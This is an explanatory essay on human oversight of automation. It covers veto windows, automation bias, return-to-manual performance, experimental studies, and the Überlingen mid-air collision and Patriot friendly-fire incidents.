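An explanation might help if the operator could see afterwards that the machine had been right, but this is usually easier to see in driving than in tracking contacts. Itoh and colleagues conclude that the operator's situation awareness is important for people to accept such a system.

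Inagaki has extended this work beyond vehicles. In 2000, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh returned to trust and self-confidence in a study of how people manage faults in time-critical tasks. Inagaki cites the study as an application of adaptive automation to process control.

### Authority and responsibility

The main objection to giving a machine this authority is as much moral and legal as practical. Inagaki and Sheridan summarise David Woods and Charles Billings as arguing that people are responsible for the safety of the systems they operate and should therefore be in command of them. It would be unfair to hold a pilot or a ship's officer responsible for a machine's action that they could not prevent.

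The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic rests on a similar idea. Drivers must have their vehicle under control at all times and be able to perform every manoeuvre required of them. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if this means a human must always be in control, automatic braking is not allowed, however many lives it might save.

Inagaki and Sheridan begin their reply by pointing out that an operator's situation awareness can fail, and that even someone who understands the danger perfectly may not have time to act. They argue that it may then be unwise to hold the operator responsible merely because the designer gave the operator all the authority. The objection assumes that an operator with authority can prevent the accident, which is often untrue in the last second before a collision.

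This is a good answer to the claim that human authority is always fairer to the operator. An officer who has two seconds to stop an attack and fails is not treated more fairly because the decision was formally theirs. But it does not settle whether the designer, the organisation that bought the system, the commander who switched it on or someone else is responsible when the machine acts wrongly. Calculating expected loss does not settle this either, because two arrangements can have the same expected loss even if nobody is responsible under one of them.

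People can also exercise authority before the emergency. In the Dutch design for uncrewed boats, crews decide before a mission which actions the machine may take by itself. An officer who decides in advance that the boat may swerve to avoid a collision has time to think about that choice and can reasonably answer for it. However, this covers only situations that the officer foresaw.

For driving, Inagaki and Sheridan favour combining the two kinds of authority, so that the machine can step in and the person can take control back. Soft protection does this by stiffening the wheel, which a driver who is sure the lane is clear can still turn. It preserves most of the benefit if drivers override it mainly when the machine is wrong, but if they override it every time, it prevents no more accidents than an ignored warning.

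### When a veto is too short to use

To use a veto, the operator has to notice the proposed action, understand it, judge whether it is wrong and press the button, all before the countdown ends.

Even a simple response such as braking can take a driver more than a second. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, had 20 students drive a simulator with cruise control that could not brake hard enough in an emergency. After several correct alerts, the students took an average of 1.29 seconds to start braking when the car ahead slowed sharply. When the alert then failed to sound and they had to judge the situation for themselves, they took 2.63 seconds.

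In the same work, Inagaki and colleagues considered a car that sounds an alert, waits two seconds and then brakes if the driver has not. Two seconds would be enough for the average student who received an alert. But for a computer simulation of such systems, they assumed that a relaxed driver who fully trusted the cruise control would need between 2.7 and 3.3 seconds. On that assumption, the car would always brake before such a driver did.

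Vetoing an action takes more thought than responding to an alert while driving, because the operator has to decide that the machine is wrong rather than just follow the alert. The students' 2.63 seconds without an alert may therefore be a better guide to veto time than their 1.29 seconds with one, and sorting out two ships' signals would surely take longer than seeing that the car ahead is braking.

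A short window limits how many mistakes an operator can prevent. Suppose an aid makes 15 mistakes in every 100 actions, and an operator who has time to check an action catches 80% of the mistakes and never stops a correct action. The operator prevents 12 of the 15 mistakes if there is time to check every action, but only 1.2 if there is time to check one in ten. In both cases the operator has a veto over all 100 actions and the system is at level 6 of the automation scale, but in the second case the system performs almost as if the operator had no veto.

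A veto that the operator cannot use in time may be worse than none. It can make designers and commanders less careful about the machine's accuracy because they believe a person is checking it, and it gives them someone to blame afterwards. Inagaki and Sheridan's argument about responsibility also implies that an operator who could not have used the veto should not be held responsible for failing to use it.

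In 1997, Inagaki, Itoh and Moray proposed an extra level of automation, numbered 6.5, for emergencies that leave no time for a veto. At this level, the machine acts immediately and tells the operator what it is doing. The operator cannot stop the action in advance, but is less likely to be surprised by it than under level 7, where the machine reports the action afterwards. When a car has to brake at once, level 6.5 describes the operator's position more accurately than a two-second countdown would.

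The right length for a veto window depends on the task. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, notes that an aircraft's ground-proximity warning sounds 20 to 30 seconds before a possible crash, while a car's collision warning may leave only a few seconds. A pilot could plausibly use a ten-second veto window, but a driver could not.

When several countdowns run at once, the operator has less time for each. If an aid proposes to take over tracking three ships and gives the operator ten seconds to object, the operator has about three seconds per ship, even with nothing else to do. Designers can test whether that is enough by mixing wrong proposals among right ones during a busy period and recording how often operators stop the wrong ones in time. If they rarely do, the designer can start the countdown earlier, group the proposals into one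 decision or have the operator set rules beforehand. When a mistake is reversible, as when software takes over a ship's track, a quick way to undo the action may protect the operator better than a few seconds to forbid it.

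## Noticing the aid's errors and taking back control

A quick way to undo an action helps only an operator who has noticed that the action was wrong. Suppose the software swaps two ships' signals as they pass each other. To correct the swap, the operator has to go through five steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong, such as a kink in a ship's trail.
2. Understand it, since the ship may really have turned.
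3. Decide to intervene instead of waiting for another update.
4. Take the ship back from the software.
5. Match the signals by hand until both tracks are right.

Automation can interfere with every step. Operators who no longer do the matching have less reason to look at the trails, and if they do see a kink, they may not remember where the two ships were heading before it. To intervene, they must trust their own reading over software that is usually right. Taking the ship back depends mostly on the controls. In the eight-vessel task it takes only a click, but the Army pilots had no way to reclaim a task under forced handoff. The last step depends on skills the operator may not have used for hours.

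Return-to-manual performance is how well an operator does the task after the automation fails or someone switches it off. Experimenters can announce that the automation is off, which tests mainly the fifth step, or let it fail silently, which tests all five. An operator can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

Failures are harder to handle when the aid gives no warning. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review of driving research, describes a study in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning. People respond better to an explicit request to take over, especially one that uses more than one sense, and more time generally helps. But a system can make that request only if it detects its own failure, and a tracker following the wrong ship does not detect its mistake.

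### Submarine track management

The experiments closest to contact tracking use a simulated submarine control room. Participants watch contacts move around their own submarine, classify them from their movements, mark the point where each comes closest, and dive when necessary.

*Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control* (Chen, Visser, Huf and Loft, 2017) reports three experiments with this task. The automation helped participants gather and analyse information but left the decisions to them. The table compares each arrangement with no automation.

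| When the automation was on | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the time | Better | Lower | Worse |
| When the participant chose | Moderately better | Lower | Worse |
| When the task load was high | No better | No lower | Worse |

Participants therefore kept much of the benefit when they did the switching themselves, but none of it when switching was automatic. Neither arrangement protected their awareness, so operators who decide when to use an aid can still lose track of what it is handling.

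None of the three arrangements significantly harmed return-to-manual performance, despite the loss of awareness. Participants may have been able to regain that awareness from the display when needed. The experiments may also have missed a small deficit.

Automation most clearly harmed a task that Chen and colleagues had not automated. This task required much the same thinking as the automated ones, and participants did it worse with every kind of automation. A person who works out where a contact is heading in order to classify it can reuse the answer when deciding whether to dive. If the software classifies the contact, the person may never work out where it is heading.

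Tatasciore and colleagues' *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, published online in 2021, compared how participants did the submarine task with no automation, with recommended actions, and with software that carried out the actions itself. Late in the session, the software got a classification wrong.

Before that failure, acting automation looked like the better design. Both kinds of automation lowered workload and improved performance on the automated tasks, but recommendations made participants worse at the task they still did alone, probably because considering each one took attention. Acting automation did not make them worse at that task, and it did not measurably harm awareness or return-to-manual performance.

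When the software made its mistake, however, people with automation that acted for them were less likely to notice than people who received recommendations. They also classified less accurately just after the failure than people who had worked by hand throughout. They could still do the job by hand, so their main problem was failing to notice that they needed to. This design would have passed an evaluation that only measured manual performance with the software switched off.

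### How much to automate, and which part

In an earlier experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, then gave 30 participants different mixes of human and computer control. Automating the last of these helped performance most while the automation worked, but harmed recovery when it failed.

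More automation of the other parts did not always leave people less aware. When the computer selected the option, participants had lower workload and better situation awareness, although their performance improved only slightly. Results were worse when participants and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. An intermediate level of automation is therefore not necessarily a good compromise, since comparing two sets of options can be more work than producing one.

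The most cited summary of this research is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) starts from this meta-analysis.

Onnasch and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that ranges from −1 (the measure always fell as automation increased) through 0 (no consistent direction) to +1 (the measure always rose as automation increased).

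| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Secondary task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve normal performance and worsen performance after the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations show how consistent this pattern was, but not how much performance was lost. Onnasch and colleagues ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so a one-second delay and a one-minute delay could count the same.

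They also reported that the trade-off was much steeper when a design crossed from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both by the same Berlin group. One of the two contributed −0.82 to the average, although its investigators described its return-to-manual effects as weak. Designers often cite the boundary as a reason to let software analyse but not decide. That caution is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin.

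Jamieson and Skraaning extend their doubts about stage-based models to averages like these. They think a power plant or a large control room differs in kind from a laboratory task, and that its behaviour emerges from too many interactions for anyone to deduce it from a scale of automation. They would rather base design principles on observations of real work. Their objection applies less to a single operator with eight contacts than to a whole operations room, where a colleague may notice what the operator has missed.

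Griffiths and colleagues' 2025 experiment supports the general pattern in a task with moving contacts. In it, 204 students managed simulated air traffic, with a median of eight aircraft in the sector, and watched for pairs that would pass too close. For half of the students, the software resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the others, it only highlighted pairs on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student had to judge whether they would conflict. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts without alerting the student.

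The two groups caught about the same proportion of these missed conflicts, but students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer. An aircraft at 510 knots, the speed in the study's example, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the required separation of 5. The delay may partly reflect differences in readiness to intervene as well as in awareness, since students with the less automated version were already judging pairs and intervening throughout the session. They also raised more false alarms.

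### Checking too little and following wrong advice

Complacency and automation bias are two explanations for why people miss an aid's errors. Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it seems dependable. Automation bias is letting an aid's advice replace one's own assessment, for example by following it despite evidence that it is wrong. The two overlap, since a person who accepts advice without looking at the evidence shows both.

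Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people checked before they accepted wrong advice. In the first of two experiments, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm came on, they had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand during the 60-second repair.

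Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed the fault. The first group's aid gave only the diagnosis, the second's also listed the necessary actions, and the third's carried them out once the participant approved. A fourth group worked without help. Participants could verify a diagnosis by clicking on the relevant gauges. The experimenters had told them that the aid was imperfect and that they should check it.

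After 18 correct diagnoses in the main session, the aid gave a wrong one, which 43% of participants followed with diagnosis only, 50% with the list of actions and 36% with automatic action. In the group without an aid, one person in 14 misidentified the same fault. The differences between the three aids were not significant, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of 14.

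Complacency accounts for only some of these errors. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every gauge they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. People who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some participants checked the gauges without taking in what they saw, which they call "looking-but-not-seeing".

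Their second experiment tested this with 88 students. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the gauges had shown. Eleven participants had accepted it. Six of them had not checked everything, and of the five who had, only one could correctly report the contradictory readings. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower.

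Those three may have read the gauge correctly and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. The questions could not rule that out, but the short viewing times in the first experiment make inattention more likely. In either case, five operators would have looked careful from their click records alone.

Some of the heavy tracker users who missed misassociations in the eight-vessel task may never have looked at the trails, while others may have looked at a kink without registering it. A reminder to check would help the first group but not necessarily the second. Marking implausible changes of course on the display would make them harder for both groups to overlook, but would also cause false alarms whenever a ship really turned.

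How an aid obtains approval may also affect how well people check. In the first experiment, participants whose aid carried out the repair took an average of 20.9 seconds to order the correct one, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two aided groups, although all three received the same diagnoses. The faster group also skipped more of the checks on the most complex faults. Participants could get the repair done sooner by approving it quickly, because checking took time.

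Giving operators a veto can let them check an aid's decision without delaying the response. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, using essentially the same task, in which the most automated aid gave operators a fixed interval for their veto. Its users spent more time checking than users of a less automated aid, and they did better when the automation broke down. Agreeing early would not have sped up the process, so they could use the wait to check. Differences in time pressure and practice make the comparison uncertain, but it suggests that a reasonably long countdown can encourage checking more than an "approve" button does.

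*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum", in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as automation improves. Suppose an aid makes ten errors in 100 actions and its operator catches 80% of them, so two get through. If a better aid makes only two errors in 100 actions but the operator catches 30% of them, an average of 1.4 get through. The better aid is still safer overall, but the operator now misses most of its errors.

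### Losing practice

Manzey and colleagues' first experiment also tested the fifth step, doing the task by hand. After three 40-minute blocks, the experimenters removed the aids and gave everyone another block of faults to handle manually. The previously aided participants diagnosed these faults as accurately as they had before using an aid, and faster, so receiving diagnoses from a machine had not stopped them from learning.

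Participants who had kept controlling the oxygen level themselves, however, got considerably better at keeping it in range between the first block and the last, while those whose aid had controlled it got slightly worse. The effect was modest, but it appeared in the one skill that only the second group's aid had taken over. Two hours is also a short time in which to lose a skill, and an operator who relies on an aid for months might lose more.

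Similarly, an operator who reviews the software's contact matches seems likely to stay good at judging them but become slow at working through a full table of signals. If the software then fails during a busy period, the operator will not be able to update every ship in 40 seconds, even with good judgement about each one.

### Can an aid predict a poor takeover?

Ideally, an aid would detect whether the operator is ready before handing back a task. It could then postpone the handoff, give more notice or avoid relying on the operator to catch its errors. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) examined whether how people felt could predict this readiness.

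Participants managed simulated air traffic with software that resolved conflicts but sometimes missed one. At intervals, they rated their workload, their fatigue and their trust in the software. The analysis tested separately whether people who are generally more tired than others are worse at taking over, and whether a given person is worse at it when more tired than usual. The second comparison is more useful for a system that has to decide when to hand a task back to the person.

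When people's trust rose above their own average, they took longer to deal with the next conflict the aid missed, but only if their general level of trust was average or high. This fits the usual account of complacency. Among people who were generally less tired than others, a rise in fatigue was followed by faster takeovers, which is harder to explain. Workload did not predict how quickly people took over.

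The 2025 experiment repeated the test, with ratings every three minutes on a scale from 1 to 10, and neither the trust result nor the fatigue result held up. Different predictors emerged when Griffiths and colleagues combined the two versions of the software. This time they predicted whether people caught a missed conflict, not how fast they responded:

| One-point rise above the person's own average | Change in the odds of catching a missed conflict | Someone who normally catches 80% would catch about |
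|---|---|---|
| Workload | Divided by 1.75 | 70% |
| Fatigue | Divided by 1.40 | 74% |
| Trust | Multiplied by 1.36 | 84% |

The last column converts the odds to percentages, using an invented starting point of 80%. A drop from 80% to 70% would matter in practice, but the findings need to be replicated before anyone builds a system on them. The combined analysis tested 24 possible effects of operators' states and found four significant ones, whereas chance would produce about one.

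Trust looks especially unsuitable as a trigger for returning work to the operator. A rise in trust came before slower takeovers in the first experiment but before better detection in the second. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may sometimes reflect a growing ability to predict the software's behavior, which would help an operator spot its errors. If so, an aid that returned work whenever trust rose would sometimes interrupt the people who understood it best.

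Workload has more support as a predictor. Loft (2018), in *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management*, concludes that adaptive automation is more likely to work if it relies on states that predict later performance, such as workload.

It is less clear what an aid should do when it detects a high workload. Operators under a high workload are less likely to catch the aid's mistakes, so having it take over more of the work is risky. Giving work back would keep them involved but add to their workload. In the eight-vessel task, a sensible compromise might be for the aid to take only ships well away from others, where a swap is unlikely, and leave the close pairs to the operator. The aid could also postpone less urgent work.

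An aid in service would need another way to obtain the ratings, since operators could not stop every three minutes to answer questions. It could use physiological measurements, but the 2025 experiment did not test whether these predict takeovers. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, favour having the system estimate fatigue because they doubt that people can judge their own mental state accurately. Yet the only predictors in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment were people's own ratings. Those ratings may be imperfect, but a sensor should have to predict takeovers better than they do.

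### Warning the operator before handing back

If the aid decides when a handoff happens, it can at least give notice. In the research that Hinss and colleagues review, people are generally slower and make more errors just after they switch tasks, and in several studies this effect grew with fatigue. In one experiment, people responded faster after a switch when they had longer to prepare, but the preparation took more time than it saved, so notice is worth giving when the task can wait.

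In driving research, an early warning to start watching the road improved drivers' awareness, as did spoken guidance about where to look. An aid on a contact display could similarly announce that it will return a ship to the operator in 15 seconds, and highlight the ship's recent trail and nearest neighbours. The operator would then start the second step, understanding the situation, before having to complete the fifth. None of the tracking experiments described here tested advance notice of this kind.

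### Practising with failures

An aid cannot warn the operator about errors it has not detected, so the operator has to be ready to find them. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment tested whether experiencing one failure prepares people for the next. Half of the participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all participants received one at the end. Of those who had already seen the aid fail, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those who had not.

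The early failure also made people check more thoroughly. Participants who had experienced it looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings in the longer sessions, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking thoroughly.

A breakdown by the length of the session is less reassuring. The table gives the number of people who followed the final wrong diagnosis.

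| | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the short sessions. With so few errors, the pattern could be chance, but it could also mean that the lesson fades within a couple of hours. Showing operators one failure on their first day may not protect them a month later.

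This evidence comes from process control. In tracking, an aid can also fail in ways that leave the display looking normal. The eight-vessel participants constantly saw their tracker drop ships, so they hardly needed to learn that it could fail, but many of them missed swaps. Practice for contact tracking should therefore include swaps as well as dropped ships. Operators would also need feedback, because they learn nothing from a swap they overlook.

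### Returning to manual work from time to time

Regular periods of manual work should maintain operators' skills and give them a reason to keep watching. The claim about skills is reasonable because Manzey's participants lost skill only in the task that their aid had performed for them. But that experiment did not test whether short manual periods would have prevented the loss.

The evidence on awareness is less favourable. In the submarine experiments by Chen and colleagues, automation that switched on and off with task load gave participants periods of manual work when the load was low, yet their awareness was still worse than that of people with no automation. A schedule that sometimes returned work in busier conditions might do better, but it would be riskier in operational use.

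In three experiments with 120 people using a multitasking simulation, workload stayed raised for a while after a task changed between manual and automatic control. A few longer manual periods may therefore be better than many short ones. The aid could also hand back the tracking of one or two ships at a time, so that the operator practises matching signals without having to rebuild the whole picture.

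### Leaving part of the task to the operator

Partial automation keeps the operator continuously involved, without handing the whole task back and forth. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) provides some experimental support for this approach. The computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they made that decision themselves. Their cursor-tracking error was highest when they did everything by hand.

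Sharing control of the steering may have a similar benefit. In a simulation, 12 people steered a seabed crawler unaided, with guiding forces on the controls, or by supervising a machine that steered. Both kinds of help improved normal steering, but only supervising reduced people's awareness when the crawler slipped or had to avoid an obstacle. A joystick could apply similar forces during cursor tracking, but there is no obvious equivalent for matching signals to ships.

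For contacts, the closest thing to partial automation is software that proposes matches for the operator to confirm. The submarine results suggest that people are more likely to notice a wrong recommendation than a wrong action. But in Manzey's first experiment, about half of the people whose aid only recommended actions still followed its wrong diagnosis. An operator who confirms hundreds of correct matches in a row may start pressing the key without checking them, like someone who opens a gauge without reading it. The software could instead accept the clear matches itself and leave the doubtful ones to the operator, who would choose between two signals without seeing a recommendation first.

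## Override in collision avoidance and air defence

Operators in an experiment lose a few points if they trust the wrong source, but airliner and missile crews have faced the same choice with lives at stake. Both kinds of crew use a machine that tracks moving objects, and they have a minute or less to decide. Official investigators have reconstructed what some of these crews did and drawn opposite lessons. After a collision in 2002, investigators wanted pilots to follow the machine more strictly. After two shootdowns in 2003, a Pentagon panel wanted missile crews to have more control over theirs.

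### How TCAS tracks aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer on board an airliner that advises the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It works independently of air traffic controllers and their radar. It relies on transponders, radio devices that automatically answer queries with the aircraft's altitude. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes how it works:

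1. TCAS queries nearby transponders. It gets each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, its bearing from a directional antenna and its altitude from the reply.
2. It predicts where the two aircraft will be closest, and recalculates the time left every second.
3. If they will pass too close, it issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic"). Above 20,000 feet, it does this when 48 seconds remain.
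4. If the danger persists with 35 seconds left, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate, so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

The design allows pilots five seconds to start the manoeuvre, which is normally a climb or descent at 1,500 feet a minute. If that manoeuvre is not enough, a stronger advisory calls for 2,500 feet a minute and allows only 2.5 seconds to respond.

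Pilots can set TCAS to off, traffic advisories only, or both traffic and resolution advisories. TCAS makes one mode change by itself, switching to traffic advisories only when the aircraft is close to the ground. The TCAS of 2002 was at level 4 on the ten-level automation scale because it recommended an action and the pilots flew it. Pilots could override it without pressing a button, by doing something else or doing nothing.

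The eight-vessel tracker had to infer which ship a signal came from. Identification is easier for TCAS because a modern transponder's reply includes the aircraft's own address. But because TCAS relies on transponder replies, it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off or issue a resolution advisory against one that does not report its altitude.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technical work had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen and cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe could see the danger but could not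 reach him.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews get a traffic advisory, with the aircraft 9.9 nautical miles apart |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; the Tupolev's pilots are already starting down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
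| 21:35:10 | The Boeing gets "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, which the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev gets "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev's crew noticed that TCAS contradicted the controller. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction ended the discussion. The copilot spoke up again after TCAS advised "increase climb", but this had no effect.

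A rough calculation from the BFU's figures shows how far apart the aircraft would have passed under other combinations of choices. It assumes that if the Tupolev had climbed, it would have done so at the standard rate for about 30 seconds, and the Boeing would have needed only a standard descent.

| | Tupolev climbs, as TCAS advised | Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed |
|---|---|---|
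| Boeing descends, as TCAS advised | About 1,500 feet | Collision |
| Boeing stays level | About 750 feet | About 1,100 feet |

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the other crew followed the controller. They would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They would also have missed if both had ignored it and relied on the controller, because he had given the Boeing no instruction.

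Overriding TCAS differs from overriding most of the aids in the experiments. A participant who took a ship back from the tracker changed only that ship's track. When a pilot descends against an advisory to climb, safety also depends on what another crew does, and the pilot cannot see that crew's advisory. The BFU noted that the Tupolev's crew did not take into account that the other aircraft had very probably received the opposite advice.

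The controller had less information than either computer. No automatic link sent him the TCAS advisories, and he told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was ahead to their right when it was to their left. The crew could see the Boeing's lights, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's altitude from its lights on a dark night.

TCAS did not resolve the contradiction either. The version on both aircraft could reverse its advice mid-manoeuvre only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. This condition stopped the advice from flipping back and forth, much as separate on and off thresholds do for an adaptive aid. But the two aircraft were descending together, less than 100 feet apart, so neither crew got a reversal. A later version, 7.1, has better logic for this situation.

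### From pilot's judgement to a duty to comply

The rules in 2002 did not clearly settle whether a TCAS advisory or a controller's instruction took priority. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. A technical annex warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but pilots had little reason to read it. The Tupolev's operations manual listed controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and treated TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ambiguity in the ICAO rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret them differently.

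The crews' training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course, but their airline had no simulator fitted with the system. According to the airline, they had never received a real advisory that required action.

According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. It also identified the contradictory rules and the night staffing as systemic causes.

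Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, points out that ICAO now also gives TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions.

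The BFU's wording distinguishes not following an instruction from doing the opposite. A pilot may decline to climb if the aircraft would stall, for example, but should not descend instead. In the calculation above, the aircraft still pass about 750 feet apart if one crew stays level and the other complies, but they may collide if one crew does the opposite of its instruction.

The BFU accepted in principle that pilots should have the final say, but argued that they have no better basis for the decision than TCAS provides. This argument is persuasive when it is dark and pilots have half a minute left. It would be less persuasive if a pilot could see that the advised path led into terrain or an aircraft without a transponder, which is why the exception for danger matters.

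### Autopilots that fly the advisory

In 2002, pilots had to switch off the autopilot and fly by hand to follow an advisory. The Boeing's captain did this within about two seconds, while his copilot was away from his seat, but the aircraft took about 12 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. Airbus has since introduced an autopilot mode, first on the A380, that flies the manoeuvre itself if the autopilot is on when the advisory comes. The pilots monitor it and can override it by disconnecting the autopilot and flying manually.

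TCAS gives the same advice in both arrangements, but a pilot who hesitates under the newer one complies by default, whereas hesitating used to mean, in effect, ignoring the advice. The newer arrangement is close to Inagaki and colleagues' emergency level, 6.5, except that the pilot can still stop the manoeuvre after it begins.

Flying advisories automatically should help most when pilots would respond slowly or clumsily. It would not necessarily have saved the Tupolev. Its pilots switched off the autopilot's control of climb and descent in the same second that the advisory arrived, because they were obeying the controller. An autopilot mode cannot help a crew that has just taken manual control to do the opposite of the advisory, so pilots still need a clear rule about whether to follow the advisory or the controller.

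### A Tornado on the Patriot's screen

Patriot is a US Army missile system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. Its software classifies each track and shows the crew the result as a symbol on a screen. Crews can operate Patriot in semi-automatic mode, in which they order each launch, or in automatic mode, in which the system launches unless they intervene. Commanders' orders limit which modes and targets a crew may choose.

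During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, almost certainly with success. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy one.

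The best publicly documented case is the shooting down of a Royal Air Force Tornado by a Patriot missile crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. On the night of 22 March, the Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait when it appeared on the Patriot crew's screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew checked its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

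The radar had followed a real object in roughly the right place. What it got wrong was the object's identity, and the inquiry found several reasons why nobody corrected the mistake in time:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought they should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have.
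- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit gave its crew no warning of it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery, and they lacked the wider picture of friendly flights.
- Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms.

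The inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement, the planning of aircraft routes and the instructions for flying without IFF. It judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had a kind of veto in that they could withhold the launch, but their training and rules favoured using the time to fire.

### What the inquiries established and what others inferred

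The RAF inquiry listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was operating without its own voice and data links to headquarters, not that the missile launched itself. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched it.

Much less is public about the second shooting, of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Its public summary indicates that Patriot identified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile, which must have been the F/A-18, but does not explain how the launch decision was made. The decision to fire on the Tornado is therefore not good evidence of what happened in the second shooting.

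The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls across the incidents. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Air defence systems did not reliably share their tracks or match them with one another's. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and its crews were trained to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. The Board warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes.

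According to SpaceNews, the summary found that Patriot had too much autonomy, which had probably contributed to the shootings. That is a reasonable reading of the third shortfall, but the Board wrote more cautiously that Patriot's design seemed poorly suited to the conditions. Automation bias is another plausible explanation, since the crew that shot down the Tornado acted on an incorrect label. But this is an inference, because neither public summary describes what the crew thought or what other evidence they considered.

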